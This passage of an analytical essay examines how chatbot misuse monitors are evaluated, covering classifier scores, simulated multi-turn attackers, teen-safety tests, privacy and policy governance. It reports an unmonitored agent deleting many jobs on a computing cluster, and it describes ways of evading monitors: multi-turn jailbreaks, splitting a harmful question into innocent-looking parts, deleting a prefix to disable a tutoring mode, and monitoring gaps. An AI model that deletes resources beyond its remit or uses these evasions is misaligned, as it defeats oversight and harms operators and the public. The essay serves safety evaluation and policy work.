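| TurnGate, live test | An attacking model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, it backs up and tries another route |

Results from recordings also depend on what the researchers keep. Shen and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded against the target model, so TurnGate's 82% success rate is a share of those attacks, not of all attempts. The recordings also end at the closure turn, so they can't show any benefit from a later block. A monitor that stopped an attacker one turn after closure, before the attacker could ask for help with a mistake, would score the same as one that never acted.

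### One classifier with two very different scores

Two studies, one by Guo and colleagues and one by Shen and colleagues, tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 and gave it the user's messages, the replies and the earlier turns. On HarmAmp, it intervened on 42% of turns in harmful conversations and reduced the share of those conversations in which Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help from 86% to 53%. On TurnGate's dataset, it missed 99.8% of about 1,200 harmful conversations.

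Much of the gap probably comes from how openly the users show what they want. Guo and colleagues required every step of a plan to work towards the harmful product, and excluded steps that only provided context. One of their plans opens with the user supplying faulty instructions for a homemade explosive and asking which steps are wrong. A classifier has a good chance of recognising the harmful intent in that first message. The attacker in TurnGate's dataset dropped any line of questioning that the target model refused, which removed many, but not all, of the openly alarming questions before any monitor saw them. In one example, the last question explicitly mentions a phishing website, and Qwen's guardrail still let the answer through.

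The results on harmless conversations support this explanation. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 9% of turns in HarmAmp's harmless conversations. In TurnGate's dataset, it blocked only 0.2% of the harmless conversations and almost none of the harmful ones.

Test results also depend on which model is answering. With the same HarmAmp plans, Llama Guard 3 intervened on 42% of harmful turns when Llama-3.1-8B was answering, 15% with Qwen3-4B and 2% with GPT-5-mini. More careful replies give a classifier less to flag. Shen and colleagues generated their training conversations with GPT-5.2, so some of the 99.8% may be due to a stronger model's guarded answers as well as to better-disguised questions.

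A flag ended the conversation in TurnGate's test, but on HarmAmp it only added a warning that the target model could ignore. The 53% therefore includes both cases the classifier missed and cases it flagged but the target model ignored the warning.

Finally, the 42% counts turns and the 99.8% counts conversations. If flags fell independently on 42% of turns, the share of four-turn conversations with at least one flag would be:

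1 − (1 − 0.42)⁴ ≈ 89%

But flags tend to cluster within conversations. In the most extreme case, the classifier would flag every turn in 42% of the harmful conversations and none in the rest. It would then miss 58% of them, still far below 99.8%. So most of the gap must come from the conversations themselves rather than the difference in counting. A company choosing a guardrail learns little from either figure unless its users write like those in the test.

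### Software as the judge

Guo and colleagues trained TrajSafe against the scores of one classifier, HarmAug-Guard, and tested it with another, WildGuard. Using a different classifier for testing helps only if the two have different weaknesses. If both rate any reply that opens with a warning as safe, for example, training would reward such replies and the test would miss the harm in them.

A shared blind spot could exaggerate TrajSafe's result considerably, but it is unlikely to account for all of it. WildGuard found harmful help in 114 of the 132 scenarios when Llama had no monitor, and in 13 with TrajSafe. If WildGuard missed the same share of harmful conversations in both conditions, the relative improvement would be unchanged. But it might miss more with TrajSafe if steering makes harmful replies look more innocent. If WildGuard caught 95% of the harmful conversations without the monitor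 but only 50% with it, the true numbers would be 120 and 26, which is still a large improvement. For TrajSafe to have made no difference, WildGuard would have to miss almost nine in ten of the harmful conversations that TrajSafe had steered.

TurnGate's test has a different weakness, because the language model that set the closure turns could judge how detailed instructions were but not whether they would work. The model knew the attacker's goal and graded each answer as a refusal, too vague to use, a partial success or a full success. It could have accepted a confident but wrong recipe as sufficient, or missed a terse hint that an experienced chemist could use. Gemini 2.5 Flash rechecked these labels and also judged the live attacks, so a mistake it tends to make could affect both the labels and the live results.

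Shen and colleagues report that the judge in their attack software gives consistent results when different language models do the judging. That makes random error less likely, but several models can share the same misconception, so comparing their verdicts with people's is a better check. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared feedback from simulated users and real people on complete interactions in which an AI agent carried out a task for a user. The simulated users' feedback was uniformly more positive, while the people's ratings varied across eight aspects of quality. The ratings measured how good the help was, not how dangerous it was, so they can't give an error rate for WildGuard. But they show that an automated judge can be wrong in a consistent direction, which a larger test would not correct.

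One person could check TrajSafe's result in this way in about eight hours. WildGuard cleared 119 of the harmful scenarios with Llama, and each has about four turns, which would take about a minute each to read. The reader would need to know enough chemistry or computer security to recognise useful help, and should not know which conversations had a monitor.

### Simulated users

Simulated users cost little, can run for as long as a test requires and can repeat the same approach against ten monitors. With them, researchers also don't have to ask volunteers to plan crimes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users can't capture the full variety of real attackers. The simulated conversations are also limited to text and a single session, so the tests leave out users who upload images, let the model operate other software or return the next day.

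The most direct evidence on simulated users comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing users on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike in style, and they lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, so the AI agents being tested succeeded more often with them than with people.

A monitor could benefit from the same effect. When TrajSafe has the target model ask about the user's purpose, a cooperative simulated attacker may reveal its harmful purpose, but a person planning a fraud would probably lie. Harmless simulated users may also make false alarms look rarer than they are, because a real person might be angry, misspell many words and leave out the reason for a question.

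However, simulated attackers can also be harder to stop than people. Shen and colleagues describe theirs, which keeps trying after each refusal, as an estimate of the upper limit of an attacker's success. Many real attackers would soon give up, but others are more skilled than simulated ones. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which multi-turn attacks written by people succeeded more than 70% of the time.

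*SimulatorArena* (2025), which shares two authors with the TrajSafe paper, takes a more favourable view, concluding that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in multi-turn evaluations of AI assistants. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding about easy mode. If simulated users make every monitor look 10 points better, the best monitor still comes first, but all the published error rates are too low. Simulations are therefore safer for choosing between two monitors than for predicting how many attacks will get through. Even the ranking could be wrong if only one of the monitors relies on asking questions, because simulated users' honest answers would help only that one.

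### From hard negatives to ordinary traffic

TurnGate wrongly blocked 16.6% of its hard negatives, which are harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones. Its rate of wrongful blocks on ordinary traffic also depends on how common such conversations are and how often it blocks other harmless ones, neither of which the test measures.

overall false-positive rate = share of look-alikes × rate on look-alikes + share of other chats × rate on other chats

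The shares here are shares of harmless conversations. The table keeps TurnGate's 16.6% and makes up the other two numbers.

| Look-alikes | Wrongly blocked among other chats | Overall false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 0.18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.02% |

The same test result is compatible with overall rates that differ by a factor of almost 40. In the last row, nearly all the false blocks come from conversations that look nothing like an attack. All of TurnGate's harmless training conversations were about chemistry or cybersecurity, so it is unclear how it would treat a Portuguese love poem or a long argument about football.

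A company can estimate its monitor's false-positive rate by running the monitor silently on live traffic, as Anthropic did with the system that flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Staff would read a random sample of the flagged conversations to see how many were harmless. If three-quarters were, the false-positive rate would be about 0.04%. Separate figures for medical questions, fiction and each major language would show whether the rate is high for some users even though the average is low.

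Misses are harder to measure because so few unflagged conversations are harmful. The company can sample more heavily among conversations that scored just below the threshold, then correct for the extra sampling when it estimates the total. It still has to read some low-scoring conversations, because a new kind of attack may get a low score. Attackers also have nothing to react to during a silent trial, so the company would have to repeat the measurement after the monitor started blocking.

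### Testing ChatGPT for Teens from outside

Outsiders can open accounts and see how the system responds, but they can't see what the company flags. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026, is a set of extra safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, tested it before and after the launch with more than 4,000 prompts. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the group's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, rated it an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT.

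To test OpenAI's alerts to parents, testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's, and posed as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit statements about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

The testers did receive four alerts on accounts they had used for weeks. The two before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch arrived within an hour. The later two were faster than the alerts in November 2025, when Common Sense Media waited between 24 and more than 48 hours, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on the severity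 of what a teenager writes.

OpenAI rejects the findings, saying that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The company told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and updated its help page only afterwards. Tom Siegel, who led the research, replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts (NPR, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

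OpenAI's objection weakens the Youth AI Safety Institute's explanation more than it weakens the result. The accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks, so either fact could explain why only they produced alerts. Only the new accounts linked for more than three hours can distinguish between these explanations, and the institute says only that there were some. If there were four, the absence of alerts would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a system that alerts parents in up to 53% of such cases. With 13, the limit would be 21%, and either rate would be low enough to alarm a parent.

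The test also can't show which part of the system failed. A classifier may have missed the messages, a human reviewer may have dismissed them, or the system may have created an alert but failed to deliver it to the parent. OpenAI could find out by looking up the accounts. Because every teenager in this test was in crisis, the test couldn't measure false alarms, so a company could pass by alerting parents whenever a child sounded sad.

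The institute's test of crisis support had a stronger design. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, so ChatGPT's replies could not influence the labels. After the new teen settings launched, ChatGPT failed to offer a crisis resource in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one. The institute did not calculate how well its raters agreed. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the teen settings may not be responsible for any difference between them.

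*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to criticism by saying its own, larger-scale data shows more helpline information reaching users under 18. That figure could rise because more teenagers are in crisis, or because ChatGPT is showing helplines to teenagers who don't need them. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of teenagers in crisis who were shown helpline information.

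Some of the dispute is about what counts as a failure. Parents can set Study Hours, when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor a teenager instead of doing their homework. The testers found that deleting a short prefix from the message turned this mode off, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. The institute counted this as a weakness, but OpenAI told Fried that this way of leaving the mode is intentional.

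ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. This funding would be more worrying if the verdict had been favourable. The institute says it has complete editorial independence.

### A three-way comparison

None of these tests compares a monitor alone, human reviewers alone, and the two together on the same live conversations. Strictly, such a comparison is impossible because blocking or steering a reply changes what the user writes next. Researchers could get around this problem in two stages.

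In the first stage, each conversation would continue under the company's existing safeguards while researchers worked on copies. The monitor would judge one copy. One group of reviewers would read the conversation without the monitor's verdict, and another would read it with the verdict. Everyone would see the conversation one turn at a time and decide at each turn whether to let it continue, steer it, stop it or call for help, so the researchers could compare timing as well as accuracy. Afterwards, a panel of specialists would judge the whole conversation without knowing who had made which decisions. The researchers would separately report any cases where the panel disagreed.

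The sample would have to include conversations that the monitor had not flagged, so that reviewers had a chance to catch its misses.

An experiment also needs far fewer conversations if it tests every arrangement on the same ones. Suppose the monitor alone catches 80% of harmful conversations, and the monitor with reviewers catches 85%. With separate samples, researchers would need about 900 harmful conversations for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a shared sample, about 280 might be enough if the reviewers caught another 7% of the harmful conversations and wrongly dismissed 2% that the monitor had caught. If each conversation takes 20 minutes to read, a reviewer would spend about 93 hours on these 280, plus time on the harmless conversations.

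This stage would still overstate how well reviewers perform alone, because somebody has already chosen what they read. A fair comparison would also give each arrangement the same budget and access to all the traffic, then measure how much harm it found. Reviewers working alone would have to rely on user reports and on reading conversations at random.

The second stage would test the effects on users. The company would randomly assign accounts to different monitoring arrangements, let each arrangement act, and track what users did next, including whether those in distress sought help. Reducing anyone's existing protection would be unethical, so specialists would handle emergencies in every group. This would make the groups more alike and differences between them harder to detect.

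Only a chatbot company could run the second stage, but a university could try a version of the first using the 278 test scenarios in HarmAmp. Guo and colleagues plan to share these with safety researchers under a restricted agreement. At about four turns per conversation, each reviewer would need about 19 hours to read one full set. The test would have the faults that come with simulated users, but nobody would have to open a private conversation, and a reviewer's mistake would hurt no one.

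## What a monitor inside the conversation cannot see or settle

Even a monitor that outperformed human reviewers in a fair comparison would make some mistakes because it sees only the conversation between a user and a model. It can't see who is typing, what they asked another chatbot yesterday or what they do after closing the window. It also applies rules that somebody else wrote. Better training does little about most of these limits. More data or a human reviewer can help with some of them, but often reduces users' privacy.

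### The same transcript from two people

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to find the current address of a woman who moved away last spring and no longer answers letters. The user might be a solicitor's clerk trying to reach her about an inheritance, or the former husband she moved to get away from. Either could type the same messages and get the same replies about public records and tracing services.

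If 1 in 100 people who have this conversation are dangerous, the most accurate score a monitor could give is 1%, and everyone would get the same score. So the operator can only block all 100 people or none. Blocking makes sense only if helping the husband is more than 99 times as bad as refusing a clerk. Training can bring the score closer to 1%, but it can't help the monitor distinguish the husband from a clerk.

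More data can sometimes help distinguish dangerous users from harmless ones. Suppose the monitor also reads earlier chats, and that 20% of the dangerous users have written in them about a violent separation, compared with 0.5% of the harmless ones. A user with such a chat then has about a 29% chance of being dangerous. But four out of five dangerous users have no such chat, and their score falls from 1% to 0.8%.

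Checking users' identities would be of limited help, because people's names and jobs don't show what they intend to do. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). A monitor designed to trust anyone who worked in a laboratory might have let them continue.

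A human reviewer who reads only the transcript faces the same 1%. The reviewer can do better by finding evidence outside the transcript, for example by phoning the firm where the clerk claims to work. That takes much longer than reading the chat, so a company could do it only for decisions with serious consequences, such as closing an account or calling the police.

The company also rarely learns what happened afterwards. If the husband finds the woman, the chat doesn't record it. The labels used to train monitors therefore describe how dangerous a conversation looked to an annotator or another model, not what the user went on to do. OpenAI could connect the Tumbler Ridge shooter to a banned account because the killings were world news, but it would probably never hear about a case of stalking. The company could ask the police what became of the people it reported, but it would learn nothing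 about those it didn't report.

### Activity spread over several conversations

One conversation may contain only a small part of what a user is doing. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, which left one person dead and seven injured. The attacker asked ChatGPT about explosive targets and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, among other things. A monitor might have flagged the question about explosive targets, but many people ask about fireworks before a holiday.

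Another example is a group that applied for remote jobs under false identities. The applicants asked language models to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, which are ordinary requests for career help. The fraud became visible only when someone compared requests from many users.

To measure the problem, Brown and colleagues used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refuse. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. When a weaker model split each question into innocent-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies, it answered 50.6% correctly. The weaker model alone scored about as well as chance, so some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, but the rest came from GPT-5's help.

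Reading one message at a time, Llama Guard 3 scored a harmful part higher than a harmless one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training it on examples of the same kind raised this to 76%. The researchers then had monitors judge the user instead of the message, by reading up to 30 of the most suspicious messages from that user's history together.

| What the monitor judges | Retrained Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) |
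|---|---|---|
| One message | 76% | 71% |
| The user's most suspicious messages together | 79% | 86% |

The extra messages helped the larger model much more, probably because it was better at recognising how they fitted together. Brown and colleagues built these histories from test questions, not real accounts, so the results are evidence that reading messages together helps, but weaker evidence of how well it would work on live traffic. Users can also adapt to this kind of monitoring, and in the same tests adaptation raised false positives considerably. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that for some models no filter with much less computing power than the model can detect every harmful request.

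When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it argued for comparing conversations and began keeping business customers' chats for 30 days, including those of organisations that had previously paid for a service that kept nothing. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not enough.

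Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on November 23, 2026. The system scans a rolling window of an organisation's traffic for signs of serious cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen login details. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example of what the system is meant to catch, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic's announcement gives no recall or false-positive rate, so outsiders can't tell how much scanning the longer window improves detection.

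An attacker can also divide the work between two companies' models. Companies can warn each other, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes sharing intelligence with authorities and other firms, where appropriate, about operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. But a company can only warn others about an operation it has recognised, and each company may see only pieces that look innocent. Nobody monitors a model that an attacker runs on a private computer, as the attacker does with the weaker model in the scenario that Brown and colleagues studied. Pooling every company's chats would close part of this gap, but it would also create a single record of much of what people ask AI.

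### The exchanges that no classifier checked

A monitor catches nothing in traffic that it doesn't read:

overall recall = share of harmful conversations that the monitor reads × recall on those conversations

A monitor that reads 90% of harmful conversations and detects 95% of those it reads catches 85.5% of all harmful conversations. If attackers find a route the monitor doesn't cover, the share of harmful conversations it reads can fall far below 90%, even when it still reads nearly all ordinary traffic.

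Anthropic disclosed a gap of this kind in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). The company uses outside firms whose workers talk to its models and rate the answers. In May 2025 it first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on the workers' conversations until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced the 133 million exchanges mentioned earlier. An internal setting had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flags for those exchanges.

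The firms, not Anthropic, had vetted these workers. According to The Next Web, the report acknowledges that many firms' checks could not have stopped someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon, and that such a person could probably have got a job there. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which was available for about two weeks without the biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and shut off access within 90 minutes.

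The later review with Claude Sonnet 5 found no clearly concerning misuse, but staff identified a few conversations that could have served a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The shortness of these exchanges is less reassuring than it seems. Each worker had 2,660 exchanges on average, or about eight a day, so someone could have pursued a project through many short chats. If Sonnet 5 judged each transcript separately, it could have missed this for the reasons that Brown and colleagues describe. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also objects to the assumption that serious help requires sustained contact, since an attacker might lack only one piece of knowledge and get it in a single exchange. Still, most of the workers were presumably doing assigned tasks,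 and the review flagged hundreds of red-teaming transcripts, so it detected some dangerous material.

Anthropic also revisited its February report, which had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It concluded that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely, and thezvi agrees that this is the right concern.

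The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes another incident that supports that concern. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored one employee's AI use, and one of the employee's agents deleted a large number of jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic learned of this from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

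A more accurate classifier would not have helped in either case, because it would not have been running. Human reviewers could not have helped because no flags reached them. Operators can catch such failures with ordinary engineering checks, such as regularly sending a known harmful request along every route into the model and confirming that the monitor blocks and records it. They can also treat a long period without flags as a warning. People were deliberately asking dangerous questions on Anthropic's platforms, so eleven months without a recorded flag should have looked wrong.

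### Reading private conversations

Anthropic could carry out that review, and learn whether anyone had used the gap, only because it had kept the transcripts.

The best argument for reading conversations is that it can protect people who take no part in them. A woman whose former husband uses a chatbot to look for her never agreed to the company's terms, and she can't report a chat she doesn't know exists. Monitoring can also protect customers whose accounts are stolen, and the privacy it invades is then the thief's. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic has seen intruders use a customer's stolen account against that customer's own systems, and caught several only by looking across many requests.

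The best argument against monitoring is that a company has to store everyone's conversations to find a few harmful ones. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it stores 9,999 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A better classifier reduces how many of these a stranger reads, but not how many the company stores, and others may want access to them. Anthropic processes requests from police and governments, which can cover the content of conversations. Monitoring may also deter people it should protect from asking for help. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might not ask a chatbot about refuges if she thought somebody could read the question.

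How much text a company needs to read depends on the harm. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house. Hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known abuse images, produced 12,614 of them (84%). Software can do this without interpreting the chat. Another 193 reports covered grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child, which are hard to recognise without reading what people wrote. A company that stopped reading text would still make most of its reports, but it would miss some of the most urgent ones.

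This favours automated scanning for a short list of severe harms, with early deletion, over letting staff browse conversations for anything that breaks a rule. It leaves open who should read the flagged chats.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an organisation can store its chats in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software, or the cloud company's on some services, scans the chats there, but neither company's staff can read them. A flag produces an alert, called a "Safety Case", that contains no prompts or replies. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the organisation's security team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Many of the companies Anthropic consulted had asked for this arrangement because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents.

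The arrangement also supplies some of the missing context. A bank's security team, for example, can look up whether a flagged employee's job is to test the bank's defences. Anthropic's reviewers would have trouble finding that out.

Alerting a customer's own staff works badly if the customer is the one misusing the model, because the alert would only warn them. Anthropic has caught commercial spyware vendors and state propaganda institutions misusing Claude. It offers the system to eligible customers, so it may be able to exclude the obvious cases. Employers can also read chats that are private from Anthropic, and someone who mentions depression to a chatbot at work may prefer a stranger to read it rather than a colleague.

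Individual users don't have this choice. The June retention rule did not affect Claude's consumer plans because Anthropic already kept those chats. OpenAI introduced a similar policy for businesses in August 2026, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. So organisations get the options that give customers the most control, though people probably confide more in a chatbot at home.

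Showing reviewers only a summary of each flagged chat would help protect people's privacy, but the software that writes the summary may misunderstand the conversation. For example, a summary might read "user is looking for a relative's address" and leave out the user's description of what he will do when he finds her. Reviewers are there mainly to correct the monitor's mistakes, and they can't correct this one without seeing the original. One compromise is to let reviewers dismiss a flag on the summary alone, but require them to open the relevant turns, and record why, before they close an account or contact the police. Other staff would need to read a random sample of the dismissed chats in full to find out how often the summaries mislead.

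### Who sets the policy

Even if the company knew for certain that 1 in 100 people asking for the woman's address was dangerous, it would still have to decide whether to refuse the other 99 to stop that one. Better training doesn't settle this, because it only makes the monitor apply the chosen rule more exactly, even if that rule is bad. With more data, the company can count the clerks, old friends and relatives it is refusing, but the data won't show how many refusals are worth one prevented attack.

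The company that sells the model usually decides what the monitor should block. When Anthropic reduced the number of biology questions that Fable 5 blocked, it first rewrote what it calls the classifier's constitution, the document that lists harmful and allowed content. It chose experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, but made the final decision itself. A nurse whose question was blocked in July might have got an answer in September, although the question was no safer.

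Anthropic also sets the thresholds at which it considers its models too dangerous without stronger precautions. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and Anthropic says that its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new test. thezvi accepts that a company sometimes has good evidence for loosening a rule, but argues that it should honour its thresholds even when it thinks a case shouldn't count, because otherwise a commitment means little. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of the risk reports but has not yet done so.

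No single party is well placed to write the whole policy. The company that makes the model knows best how it fails, but it profits from satisfied customers and, as critics said of the hidden limits on Fable 5, from slower rivals. A legislature has more authority to decide what nobody may do, as with images of child abuse, but it can't revise a list of permitted virology questions every month. A customer has a good claim to set rules for its own service. The school in the tutoring example can forbid the model from supplying finished essays because the school is responsible for the marks, but that responsibility doesn't entitle it to switch off a safeguard for suicidal pupils.

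A human reviewer can make an exception when a rule produces an absurd result. The reviewer then applies their own values instead of the policy's, so two users with the same request may get different answers depending on who reads it.

### Contesting a decision

A user whose request fails can rephrase it or explain the reason for it, but so can an attacker. For more serious decisions, such as closing an account, OpenAI has an appeals process, and Anthropic's transparency hub links to a page on warnings and appeals.

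An appeal can bring in context the monitor lacked. The clerk could send a letter from the law firm, and a reviewer could check that the firm exists. This only works if the company discloses the intervention, which it doesn't do with undisclosed steering. The company also has to tell the clerk which messages broke which rule, and give the case to someone who did not make the original decision.

Appeals are too slow to help a user whose reply was blocked, because they will often have found the information another way before anyone answers. Appeals can still help find faults in the system, because if reviewers reverse most of the appealed decisions under one part of the policy, either the classifier is misapplying that part or the policy itself is wrong. The share of appeals that succeed is not the false-positive rate, since many people who are wrongly refused go elsewhere instead of appealing.

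A complaint that the monitor misread a message is fairly easy to resolve, because a reviewer can compare the message with the policy. Only someone with the power to change the policy can resolve a complaint that it is unfair. If the policy bans all help with finding private addresses, for example, the reviewer has to reject even a reasonable appeal. A company could send such cases to an outside board, as Facebook does with some disputed posts, and publish the rulings without the private details.

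The woman has no way to appeal. If someone posts her address on a social network, she can report the post, but if a monitor lets a chatbot help her former husband find her, she never learns there was a decision to contest. Almost all the complaints the company receives therefore come from people it has refused, which puts pressure on it to block less. To hear about the harm from blocking too little, it would have to consult organisations that work with victims of stalking and domestic violence when it writes the policy.
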